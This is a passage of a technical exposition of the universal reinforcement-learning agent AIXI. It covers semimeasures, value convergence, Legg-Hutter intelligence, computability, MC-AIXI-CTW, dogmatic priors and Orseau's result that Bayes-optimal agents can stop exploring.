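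If q₃ is the true program, the agent receives a reward of 0, then takes α for the rest of its life and ends with a total of 1, half of what it could have had. Its later percepts can't correct the mistake, because q₁ and q₃ predict the same percepts for α.

### Programs that stop

Each of these three programs prints a percept whenever it receives an action. Many real programs do not, because they halt or enter an endless loop without printing anything more. Suppose a fourth program, 11 bits long, loops before its first percept. The total weight is then 9u, and after the action α the reward 0.5 has probability 7/9. No other percept has any probability, so the probabilities sum to 2/9 less than 1.

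Mathematicians call such an object a *semimeasure*. The probabilities it assigns to all one-symbol continuations of a string x may add up to less than the probability of x, whereas under a probability measure they add up to exactly the probability of x.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether a program will go on printing, so none can remove exactly the defective programs. With them included, one can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(q)) to a running total each time a program q has printed x. Leike shows that a mixture over only those programs that print forever is harder to compute. Solomonoff's remedy was to keep all the programs and divide the probability of each next symbol by the sum over all next symbols. This makes the probabilities sum to 1 and preserves their ratios, but one can no longer approximate the result from below.

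Missing probability also affects AIXI's decisions. In Hutter's equation, W includes only programs that print all m percepts. A program that gives a reward of 1 at each of the first two steps and then stops therefore contributes nothing to the value of a three-step plan, even though the agent would have received two rewards. Leike instead defines value step by step, which counts the rewards until the output stops, and shows that this version correctly maximizes expected reward. Both definitions give the missing future a value of 0, the lowest possible. Researchers disagree about whether that missing future should represent the agent's death or ignorance about what comes next.

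### What AIXI learns

The main positive result about learning is *on-policy value convergence*. Let μ be any environment in the class and π any policy, and let π act in μ. Then, with probability 1,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

as the history h grows. In other words, the agent comes to estimate correctly how much reward its own policy will earn. Hutter proved a weaker version in 2005, in which the difference vanishes on average, and Leike proves the version with probability 1.

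The proof has three steps. First, the mixture ξ gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, so anything that has positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ. Second, a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins states that under this condition, the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ assign to any future event, however distant, tends to zero as the history grows. Third, discounted reward lies between 0 and 1, so the values under ξ and μ differ by at most that largest difference.

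Both forecasts assume that the agent keeps following π. In the two-arm example from the last section, the agent that never tries the unknown arm estimates its own value at exactly 0.5 from the first step, so the theorem holds. If the unknown arm is good, the agent's policy is worth half as much as the best one, even though its estimate is correct.

This problem does not arise in pure prediction, where someone who bets on rain sees the same weather as someone who bets on sunshine, and each can work out what the other bet would have earned. An agent that takes α, however, never sees the percept that β would have produced. In 2003 Hutter wrote that the convergence of ξ to μ gave "hope" that AIXI's actions would converge to those of an agent that knew μ, and stated as a claim that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. He noted that accurate predictions alone did not establish this. He also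 used the heaven-and-hell pair to show that no policy can come close to the best reward in every environment.

Smaller classes of environments also allow a guarantee about actions. Hutter calls a policy *self-optimizing* if its average reward per step approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as the lifetime m grows. He reports that if a class has such a policy, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is also self-optimizing.

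The link between Bayesian regret and regret in a single environment makes this plausible. If some policy has vanishing regret per step in every environment, then the Bayes-optimal policy for the same lifetime has vanishing Bayesian regret per step, and its regret per step vanishes in each environment too. Hutter lists bandits, ergodic MDPs, some POMDPs and repeated games among the classes that qualify. The class of all computable environments doesn't qualify because it contains heaven and hell. The agent's horizon also has to grow with its lifetime, which a fixed discount factor such as 0.9 doesn't allow.

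### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Hutter also proposed a way to rank agents. One policy is at least as intelligent as another if, after every history, it has at least as much expected future reward under ξ. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this idea into a number in 2007. They had collected informal definitions from several academic fields and condensed them into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In Leike's version with discounting, the Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

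Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all environments in the class, w is the universal prior, and V(π, ν) is the value before the first step.

Since values are linear, the right-hand side equals V(π, ξ), the value of π in the mixture. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest value in ξ, so it has the highest possible Υ. Anyone who accepts the measure must therefore also accept that AIXI is the most intelligent agent, but the proof is not independent evidence that AIXI performs well.

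Genewein and colleagues state that no agent has a higher average reward than AIXI under the same prior, but that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. They also mention the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in this one. A narrower class of environments would answer this objection only by adding strong assumptions about the world. The choice of universal machine U also matters, because an agent built on one machine may score badly under a measure built on another.

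No policy reaches a score of 0 or 1, because the environment that always gives reward 0 and the one that always gives reward 1 are both computable and have positive weight. AIXI has the highest score, and an agent that minimizes expected reward under ξ has the lowest.

Leike shows that computable policies can score arbitrarily close to either end of the range. To get near the top, a policy can store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and do anything afterwards. With γ = 0.9, a table for 29 steps brings the policy within 0.05 of AIXI's score. If there are only two possible percepts, the table needs about 537 million entries, one for each sequence of up to 28 percepts. The table exists mathematically, but nobody has a general method for filling it in.

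### How far AIXI is from computable

A number is computable if some program can print it to any requested accuracy and then stop. It is *limit computable* if some program prints an endless series of guesses that converge to it. One can stop such a program at any time and use the latest guess, but in general one cannot tell how accurate that guess is.

Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit computable. Leike's thesis states that by default it is not, and traces the difficulty to ties between actions. A program cannot always distinguish a tie from a very small difference in value. Suppose that actions α and β have exactly the same value, and that a program's successive estimates of the difference are +0.1, −0.01, +0.001 and so on. The estimates converge to zero, but the action that looks better changes each time, so the program never settles on one, even though either would do.

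The difficulty disappears if the policy only has to be ε-optimal, meaning that its value is always within ε of the best attainable. A program choosing between two actions can then keep its current choice until the other action's estimated value is higher by, say, ε/2. Because the estimates converge, the program switches only finitely often and ends with an action that is nearly as good as the best. Leike proves that ε-optimal versions of AIXI are limit computable.

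They are still not computable, at least for some universal machines. If the agent knew which computable environment it was in, a program could compute an ε-optimal policy, and an exactly optimal policy would be limit computable. Uncertainty over all programs makes both tasks harder. Leike's upper bound for exact AIXI is limit computability by a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will halt.

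Hutter's own computable version is AIXItl, which limits programs to length l and computing time t per step. It searches all proofs up to some length for programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. At each step it runs every verified program for at most time t and takes the action that the program with the highest estimate outputs. Hutter argues that AIXItl is superior to every other agent with the same limits. Its total computing time per step is of the order t · 2ˡ, and the factor 2ˡ is already about 10³⁰ for programs of 100 bits.

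Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated. Running the limit-computable approximation of an ε-optimal agent for a fixed time would be simpler and, unlike AIXItl, would approach AIXI as the time increased.

### MC-AIXI-CTW and later approximations

Researchers first tried to approximate AIXI on very small problems. Hutter mentions a 2006 brute-force version for repeated two-player, two-action games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and a 2008 proposal to sample programs at random according to their weights. The best-known approximation is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published in 2011. It replaces both impossible parts of the equation, the sum over all programs and the complete tree of future actions and percepts.

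It replaces the set of all programs with *context trees*, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. One tree might use only the last bit, while another uses the last bit and, if that was a 1, the two bits before it. Simpler trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI. The number of trees grows extremely fast with depth, and there are already 458,330 with a depth of at most 5 bits. A data-compression method called context tree weighting (the CTW in the name) computes the exact mixture over all of them quickly, because a new bit changes only the entries along a single path from the root to a leaf.

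The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search (the MC), a method that had recently succeeded in computer Go. It simulates many possible futures, drawing percepts at random from the mixture. In each simulation, it prefers actions that led to high reward in earlier simulations, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. It then takes the action with the best simulated results.

Veness and colleagues gave the same agent several games without telling it the rules, including tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature form of poker) and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze. Hutter reported that it learned to play all of them by trial and error, and he considered Pac-Man the most impressive. But the games are small, and the agent lacks most of AIXI's generality. A context tree of limited depth cannot represent an environment in which the next percept depends on something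 far in the past. Hutter proposed adding long-term memory and better planning heuristics next.

He also wrote that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and that a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might do it. Leike reports that by 2015 a different kind of algorithm, the deep Q-network, had achieved 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 Atari games. It trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action directly, without a mixture over environments or planning ahead.

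Later theoretical work has looked for versions of AIXI that are closer to being runnable. One approach replaces the universal prior with Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 *speed prior*, which divides each program's weight by its running time, so a program that needs a million steps to produce the data gets a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have. This makes the predictions computable, but Genewein and colleagues still regard the resulting agents as impractical.

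Genewein and colleagues also describe work by Catt and colleagues in 2023 and by Kim and Lee in 2026 showing that the predictor can, in principle, replace most of AIXI's planning. Grau-Moya and colleagues argued in 2024 that one could train a large neural network to approximate a universal predictor. On this view, training today's language models on internet text is a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They add that practical algorithms that scale "remain elusive", and that the theory of universal agents has not been the main driver of modern AI.

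## Priors that make AIXI behave badly

AIXI's prior depends on the universal machine U, because U determines which programs are short. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any computable policy, even one that never does anything, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a small threshold. Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*, because the threat of hell (a reward of 0 forever) for deviating makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

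### Environments and their twins

Let π be a computable deterministic policy. For each environment ν, we define a twin that gives every percept the same probability as ν does as long as all the agent's actions agree with π. From the first action that deviates from π, the twin gives reward 0 at every step, whatever the agent does next. A program for the twin needs only a program for ν, a program for π, and a few lines that compare the agent's actions with those of π, so the twin is computable and belongs to AIXI's class.

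Now choose a small number ε and move prior weight from the environments to their twins. Each environment keeps a fraction ε of its weight, and the remaining 1−ε goes to its twin. If ξ is the old mixture and ξ_twin is the mixture of the twins with the same weights, the new mixture is

ξ′ = ε · ξ + (1−ε) · ξ_twin.

The new prior is still universal because every environment still has positive weight. A machine that produces such a prior is easy to describe. For ε = 1/16, the machine first reads four bits. If all four are 0, which happens for one in sixteen random programs, it runs the rest of the program as U would. Otherwise it runs the rest as U would only until the agent deviates from π, and from then on it prints rewards of 0.

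Leike and Hutter use a single twin of the whole mixture ξ. The same argument works if each environment has its own twin, and this version also applies to classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture.

### Why the agent never deviates

Suppose the agent has followed π up to now and has seen the history h.

1. Every environment gave h the same probability as its twin did. Bayes' rule has therefore multiplied both weights by the same factor, and the originals together still have posterior weight ε, while the twins have 1−ε.
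2. If the agent keeps following π, it can expect the same reward from the twins as from the originals. The value of π in ξ′ is therefore V(π, ξ, h), its value in the old mixture.
3. If the agent takes any other action, the twins pay 0 forever. The originals pay at most 1 per step, so their value is at most 1. The value of deviating is therefore at most ε · 1 + (1−ε) · 0 = ε.
4. Whenever V(π, ξ, h) is greater than ε, the action that π prescribes is therefore strictly better than every other action, and the Bayes-optimal agent takes it.

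These steps don't depend on the discount function. In the two-arm problem with a trap, patience didn't make the agent more willing to explore, because the possible loss lasted as long as the possible gain. The dogmatic prior creates the same situation in every environment.

### Doing nothing for 0.2 a step

Let π be the policy "do nothing", let ε = 0.1, and suppose that doing nothing gives a reward of 0.2 at every step. The agent can also press a button. In the true environment, every press gives a reward of 1. In the twin, the first press leads to a reward of 0 forever.

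| Environment | Posterior weight | Value of doing nothing | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Twin | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For simplicity, the table leaves out all other environments. Pressing is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so the agent does nothing and receives 0.2. This reward was certain in both environments, so the weights stay at 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent faces the same choice even a thousand steps later. Random rewards would make no difference. If doing nothing gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, each percept would multiply both weights by the same factor, 0.2 or 0.8, and their ratio would still be one to nine.

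A single press would show the agent which environment it is in, since the next reward would be either 1 or 0. But the agent never presses, and everything it sees while doing nothing is equally likely in both environments. It loses 0.8 per step for as long as it runs. Its estimate of its own future reward is exactly right, so on-policy value convergence holds.

The agent also chooses correctly given its prior. Anyone who believed that a button had a 90% chance of ending all future reward would leave it alone and accept a reward of 0.2 a step. The problem is the prior, which has 90% of its weight on punishments that nobody has reason to expect.

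The agent can learn its mistake if the reward for doing nothing falls low enough. If doing nothing started to pay only 0.05 per step, and the agent expected this to continue, pressing would be worth more (0.1 against 0.05). The agent would press, receive 1 and discard the twin. With a smaller ε, the reward would have to fall further. With ε = 0.001, the agent keeps doing nothing even if that pays 1 only once every 500 steps on average, because this is still worth 0.002 per step.

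For the theorem to apply from the first step, π's value in ξ must also exceed ε at the start, so Leike and Hutter choose ε last. After any history, the mixture still contains some environments that will give reward, so π's value in ξ is always positive. There are only finitely many histories of up to k steps, so ε can be set below the lowest of these values, and AIXI then copies π for at least k steps. With geometric discounting at 0.9, copying π for 29 steps brings AIXI's initial value within 0.05 of π's in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, some universal prior makes it copy π for its whole life, and π then doesn't have to be computable, because a finite table can hold all its actions.

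A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform badly even on very simple tasks. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that predicts the next bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Some computable policy gets exactly every third bit right and so earns an average of 1/3 per step. With the dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. In a bandit, AIXI can get stuck on any arm with a positive expected reward. It avoids this only if its horizon is a single step, because the threat of losing later rewards then doesn't affect its choice.

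A narrower class of environments can exclude the twins. An ergodic MDP contains no hell, so a Bayesian agent whose class contains only ergodic MDPs gives the twins no prior weight. If its effective horizon also grows without limit, its value converges to the optimal value. AIXI lacks this protection even in an ergodic MDP, because its class still contains that MDP's twins.

### A prior under which every action is equally good

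Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine reads the first m bits of its program as a list of switches, one per step, and runs the rest of the program as U would. If the switch for a step is 1, the machine changes the agent's action from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 before passing it to the program, and otherwise it passes the action unchanged.

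All 2ᵐ lists of switches have equal weight, so the program receives each action with probability ½ whatever the agent does. Experience doesn't help, because the switch for each step is independent of the others. The agent's percepts have the same distribution under every policy, so all policies have the same value and are optimal. AIXI's actions then depend entirely on how its designer breaks ties.

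This machine is more artificial than the dogmatic one because it has to be built for a particular lifetime and has no programs of m bits or fewer. If the agent lives one step longer, its last action reaches the program unchanged, and the proof fails.

### What happens to the optimality results

A policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence is its value in the universal mixture. AIXI scores highest when it uses the same universal Turing machine as the measure, but with a different machine it can score close to the minimum. To show this, Leike and Hutter take a computable policy that scores close to the minimum and give AIXI the dogmatic prior for that policy. AIXI then follows the policy for long enough to get nearly the same score under the original measure.

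They get the same result by keeping AIXI fixed and changing the measure used to score it. If AIXI's first action is α, a universal prior can put 99.9% of its weight on an environment where starting with α leads to hell and starting with any other action leads to heaven. When the measure uses this prior, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that never starts with α scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a universal prior that brings the policy's score as close to the maximum as desired.

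Hutter also proved in 2002 that AIXI is *Pareto optimal* under every universal prior, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the result doesn't rule out bad behavior under some priors.

To prove this, suppose some policy σ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two policies must differ, so there is a history h that both could produce and after which they choose different actions. In an environment that produces the percepts in h and then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one π chooses, and reward 0 forever otherwise, π does better than σ. This contradicts the assumption.

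Leike and Hutter call such environments the "buddies" of π. A buddy is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. For example, if AIXI's first action is to press a button, AIXI does not Pareto-dominate the policy "do nothing", because in some computable environment pressing the button leads to hell and waiting leads to heaven. The buddy needs only finitely many states, so the result holds even for the class of all finite POMDPs.

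The class of all computable environments has no self-optimizing policy either. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI no longer has any optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of machine. They regard AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence, but one that may still serve as a gold standard.

### Why prediction survives a bad machine

Solomonoff's predictor also depends on U, but a bad choice of U harms it far less than it harms AIXI. In the last section, the predictor made at most 100 mistakes on a sequence with a 100-bit program. On the dogmatic machine that starts by reading four bits, the same program with four zeros in front prints the same sequence. This program has 104 bits, so by the counting argument the predictor makes at most 104 mistakes. The machine can add at most four mistakes to a predictor's bound, whereas an agent that uses it may lose 0.8 per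 step forever.

This is an example of the *invariance theorem*, which says that switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. The constant is roughly the length of a *compiler*, a program that makes one machine imitate the other. It can be large. On the indifference machine, for example, even the shortest program has more than m bits, so the bound doesn't guarantee fewer than m mistakes. But the constant is fixed in advance and doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

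A predictor sees the next bit regardless of its guess, so each mistake eliminates the misleading programs, which held at least half of the total weight. But an agent on the dogmatic machine can make the same mistake at every step without receiving a percept that counts against it. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI.

### Optimality relative to a prior

One reply is that AIXI was only ever meant to be optimal relative to its prior, which is all that Genewein and colleagues claim for it. Leike and Hutter's theorems don't contradict this claim, but it is weaker than it sounds, because an AIXI that does nothing and receives a reward of 0.2 per step also has the highest expected reward under its own prior. The reply also doesn't quite fit the history. Hutter still wrote in his 2005 book that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, and his 2015 paper with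 Leike undermined this expectation.

Genewein and colleagues also write that AIXI will eventually outperform more specialized algorithms as a set of test tasks becomes broad enough to approach the Legg-Hutter measure. This claim holds only if the measure and the agent use the same machine or similar ones. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score near the minimum on the broadest possible set of tasks if the weights on those tasks come from an ordinary machine.

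They report that many consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit because of the invariance theorem. This argument fails for an agent's actions. They allow that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Such data would help a dogmatic agent only if it showed what happens after a departure from the agent's policy. A longer record of doing nothing would leave the original environments and their twins with the same relative weights.

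More recent versions of the theory also need a universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that are part of the world they predict, but they still start from a Solomonoff prior.

### The search for a natural machine

Another reply is that nobody would choose the dogmatic machine by accident. Unlike an ordinary programming language, it contains a description of one particular policy and a rule for punishing every departure from it.

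There is some reason to think such a language would be safer. The program for a twin would be longer than the program for the original, because it has to include π and the rule about deviations. A program that gives reward 1 forever after a deviation would be almost the same length as the twin's. The hell and heaven environments would therefore have similar prior weights, and their effects would roughly cancel. The dogmatic machine upsets this balance by shortening only the programs for hell. This argument is not a proof, and turning it into one would require a definition of a natural machine.

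Leike and Hutter discuss two attempts to define a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how often other machines emulate them. A machine that receives random bits will sometimes emulate another machine, and it does so more often if the compiler is short. These probabilities define a random walk from machine to machine, and the natural machines would be those where the walk spends the most time in the long run. Müller found that no stable long-run distribution exists.

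The other idea is to pick a reference machine U and accept only machines with short compilers to and from U. This would limit how far a machine could favour complicated and unusual environments. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the compiler lengths for their bad machines, which makes it possible to test the proposal.

The proposal rules out the indifference machine if the lifetime is long. That machine may need m extra bits to run an ordinary program, which is a million bits for a lifetime of a million steps. The dogmatic machine, however, needs at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is four bits for ε = 0.1 and ten bits for ε = 0.001. In the other direction, the compiler has to describe U, π and ε, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. An interpreter that runs one everyday programming language in another takes thousands of bits, so a limit high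 enough to accept both languages would almost certainly also accept the dogmatic machine.

A bad machine can even have a compiler of length zero in one direction. One such machine defeats AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which runs only programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. The machine runs every program as U would, but it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If it found one, it would print an impossibly high estimate of future reward. Assuming the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine always produces the same output as U.

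But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such axioms, if consistent, cannot prove their own consistency. If AIXItl relies on Peano arithmetic for its proofs, it therefore cannot rule out the impossible estimate for any program, so it verifies none of them and has nothing to run. Yet every program for U runs on this machine with no extra bits.

Any limit on compiler length also needs a reference machine, and choosing that machine raises the original question again. Even a natural machine would not make AIXI optimal in every environment. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails to learn optimal behaviour in some computable environments under every universal prior.

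### Teaching the agent first

If the agent would never leave its policy by itself, an operator could override its choices in an initial teaching phase and force it to try a wide range of actions. In the button example, one forced press is enough, because the reward of 1 eliminates the twin and the agent then keeps pressing the button. Supporters of this idea expect that after a long enough teaching phase, all agents with universal priors would reach much the same conclusions, although an absurd prior might require an extremely long phase.

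It is hard to know when to stop teaching. Suppose the operator plans to teach for a million steps. One can then change the twins so that they punish deviations only after those steps. The agent presses the button thousands of times under supervision, and each press gives a reward of 1 in both the original and the twin. When the teaching ends, the weights are still 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent returns to doing nothing. For any one prior, the total weight of twins that start punishing after step n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a longer teaching phase would eventually work. But the necessary length depends on the prior, and nothing that happens during the teaching shows whether it has gone on long enough.

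Some false beliefs are also too dangerous for an operator to correct by demonstration. For example, a prior might give most of its weight to worlds that match ours in every observation so far but in which destroying the sun would bring enormous rewards. Even for less extreme actions, the operator has to know in advance which ones are safe to force, because the agent could not recover from a real trap. The agent would then depend on the operator's prior as well as its own.

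## Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

Orseau's 2010 paper, *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, showed that no prior guarantees that AIXI will eventually learn to act well, even on average over time. This result covers ordinary priors as well as dogmatic ones, which arise only from an odd choice of universal machine. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, recall that Hutter had conjectured in his book that AIXI would eventually learn to act well, at least on average over time.

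### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if, in every environment of the class, its value approaches the best value still attainable. Let π act in μ, let h be the history before step t, and let V\*(μ, h) be the highest value that any policy has in μ after h. The gap at step t is

Δₜ = V\*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h).

Both values start from the history that π itself has produced, so the gap measures only future losses. There are three main versions of the requirement:

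- *Strong* asymptotic optimality: Δₜ → 0 with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality *in mean*: the expected gap E[Δₜ] → 0.
- *Weak* asymptotic optimality: the average (Δ₁ + … + Δₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1.

Strong asymptotic optimality implies both weak asymptotic optimality and asymptotic optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. For example, suppose one arm of a bandit gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and γ = 0.9. A policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal, because its mistakes become rare. But each mistake lowers the value at that step by 0.1, so the gap from the optimal value does not converge to zero. Nothing here is random, so the expected gap equals the actual gap, and the policy isn't optimal in mean either.

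Optimality in mean allows much longer lapses if they are improbable. Suppose that, independently for each k, a policy has probability 1/k of pulling the bad arm from step 2ᵏ until just before step 2ᵏ⁺¹. The chance of a lapse at any given step tends to zero, so the policy is optimal in mean. But the probabilities 1/k have an infinite sum, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many lapses. By the end of each one, the agent has spent at least half of its steps so far on the bad arm, so the average gap doesn't tend to zero.

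An agent can be strongly optimal and still make infinitely many mistakes if it makes them at random. If it pulls the bad arm at step t with probability 1/t, independently at each step, its gap is at most 1/t, because its value averages over draws it has yet to make.

All three versions allow any finite number of mistakes, including falling into a trap. In hell every policy has value 0, so the gap is 0 and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter think this is probably unavoidable for any learner in environments with traps. AIXI fails to meet even this standard.

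### Orseau's theorem

Orseau's result covers every static prior, meaning one the designer fixes before the first step and that changes only through Bayes' rule. The journal version is *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). The proof below follows Leike and assumes for simplicity that the agent breaks ties between actions by a fixed rule.

In the first environment, μ, the agent starts in a room where action β gives reward ½ and keeps it there. Action α sends it through a corridor, where every reward is 0, and back to the room. If the agent enters at step t, the corridor is just long enough that at most 1/t of the discount weight remaining at entry is left when it exits. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is 66 steps long at t = 1,000 and 132 at t = 1,000,000. If the discount function is computable, μ is too, and therefore has positive prior weight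 w(μ).

The first half of the proof shows that a Bayes-optimal agent in μ enters the corridor only finitely often.

1. Suppose the agent is in the room at step t and is about to take α. The true value of its policy is then at most 1/t, because it will receive nothing until it comes out of the corridor.
2. It could take β forever instead. That is worth ½ in μ and at least 0 in every other environment, so in the mixture it is worth at least w(μ | h)/2. Since μ has predicted every percept with certainty, Bayes' rule has never lowered its weight, and w(μ | h)/2 is at least w(μ)/2.
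3. The agent follows the policy with the highest value in the mixture, so it must estimate the value of its own policy at w(μ)/2 or more.
4. Whenever it enters the corridor, it therefore overestimates its own future reward by at least w(μ)/2 − 1/t. On-policy value convergence implies that this error tends to zero, so the agent must stop entering.

For example, if w(μ) = 0.01, the agent's estimate is at least 0.005. At step 1,000 the true value of entering is at most 0.001, so an agent that enters overestimates the value by at least 0.004. It can make an error of that size only finitely many times.

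For the second half, let t₀ be a step at which the agent is back in the room after its last visit to the corridor. A second environment, ν, is identical to μ before t₀, but from t₀ on, taking α in the room leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever. A program for ν consists of a program for μ, the number t₀ and a few extra lines, so ν is computable and also has positive prior weight.

Before t₀ the agent receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it takes the same actions. Afterwards it takes only β, which pays ½ in both, so it never discovers the better path. Its value is ½ and the best attainable value is 1, so the gap is ½ at every step from t₀ on. This rules out all three kinds of asymptotic optimality. Leike reports that Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent settles for its current strategy when further exploration doesn't seem worthwhile.

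The proof assumes only that μ and ν are in the class and that the prior gives both positive weight. The theorem therefore holds for every prior over any countable class that contains all computable environments. With another universal machine, the agent may stop exploring at a different step, but it still stops. Suppose a designer gives ν enough weight that the agent tries α at t₀. In μ that attempt fails, and the agent still makes its last visit to the corridor at some later time. The new prior then fails in an environment where the path opens after that visit, because the agent never goes back to the corridor.

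### A calculation with discount factor 0.9

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. In environment νᵢ, action 1 gives a reward of 0 before step i and 1 from step i on, with steps numbered from 0. In ν∞, action 1 always gives 0. The agent assigns ν∞ a prior weight of ½ and each νᵢ a weight of 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)), so ν₀ has weight ¼.

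At step 0, never trying action 1 is worth 0.5. Trying it once, and staying with it if it pays 1, is worth

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent must explore at some point. Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every νᵢ with i ≤ 100. The remaining νᵢ have a total prior weight of 1/204, against ½ for ν∞, so their posterior weight is 1/103 and that of ν∞ is 102/103. Taking action 0 teaches the agent nothing, so these weights stay the same until it tries again.

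Even if action 1 were certain to pay 1 by now in all the remaining νᵢ, another try would be worth at most

(102/103) · 0.45 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.455.

Staying with action 0 has value ½, so the agent never explores again. If the true environment is ν₂₀₀, the agent receives a reward of ½ at every later step, although it could have received 1 from step 200 on.

The agent may well stop much earlier. After a failure at step k, the remaining νᵢ have posterior weight 1/(k+3). With γ = 0.9, the threshold for trying an unknown arm is 1/11, so the agent stops exploring after any failure at step 8 or later. A more patient agent still stops, but takes longer. With γ = 0.999, the threshold is 1/1001, so the agent stops after any failure at step 998 or later.

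### When a Bayesian agent does learn to act well

In some smaller classes, Bayes-optimal agents are asymptotically optimal. The main tool for proving this is Hutter's self-optimizing theorem, which Leike states for discounted rewards. Let a policy π act in μ and produce the history h. Suppose that there is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … such that, as h grows,

V\*(ν, h) − V(πₜ, ν, h) → 0 for every ν in the class.

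Then the value of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ also approaches V\*(μ, h) on these histories, with probability 1.

The argument is the same as for average reward per step, except that the averages over environments now use posterior weights. The average gap of πₜ tends to zero, and the Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average gap, so its average gap tends to zero too. Since w(μ | h) stays away from zero with probability 1, the gap in μ must also tend to zero.

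A class can have an asymptotically optimal policy even if the Bayes-optimal policy is not one, so Orseau's theorem does not contradict the existence of asymptotically optimal agents. Leike traces the confusion on this point to the original wording of Hutter's theorem, which is not very explicit about where the histories come from. An asymptotically optimal policy does well on the histories it produces. In Hutter's theorem, however, πₜ has to do well on the histories that π produces in μ, so π has to explore enough for both πₜ and the Bayes-optimal policy.

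In the corridor example, suppose another policy keeps trying α and finds the path with reward 1. A Bayes-optimal agent that takes over at that point continues to collect the reward. If it had chosen the actions from the start, it would never have found the path.

Leike explains why an agent cannot achieve strong asymptotic optimality by seeking information until some step t and acting Bayes-optimally from then on. The agent should switch when the Bayes-optimal policy's value is close enough to the best value in μ, but it cannot check this without knowing μ.

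The theorem applies to an agent that chooses its own actions only if the policies πₜ do well whatever the agent has done before. Such policies exist in ergodic MDPs with finitely many states if the effective horizon grows without limit. Hutter's πₜ ignores the history, explores the whole MDP from scratch, and then uses what it has found. Because the MDP is ergodic, this exploration takes a fixed number of steps from any starting state, for a given accuracy and confidence.

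Suppose exploring from scratch takes 1,000 steps, and let the discount weights be γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)), so that the total weight from step t onwards is 1/t. The next 1,000 steps then carry a fraction 1,000/(t+1,000) of the remaining weight, which is 10% at step 9,000 and 0.1% at step 999,000. Since exploring from scratch sacrifices less and less of the value, the Bayes-optimal agent's gap tends to zero on its own histories.

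With γ = 0.9, practically all the remaining discount weight is on the next 1,000 steps, however old the agent is, so πₜ never becomes nearly optimal. The conclusion also fails for a bandit, which is an ergodic MDP with a single state: an agent that gives the unknown arm a 5% chance of being good never pulls it. A dogmatic prior can produce the same result in larger ergodic MDPs.

### Limits for every deterministic policy

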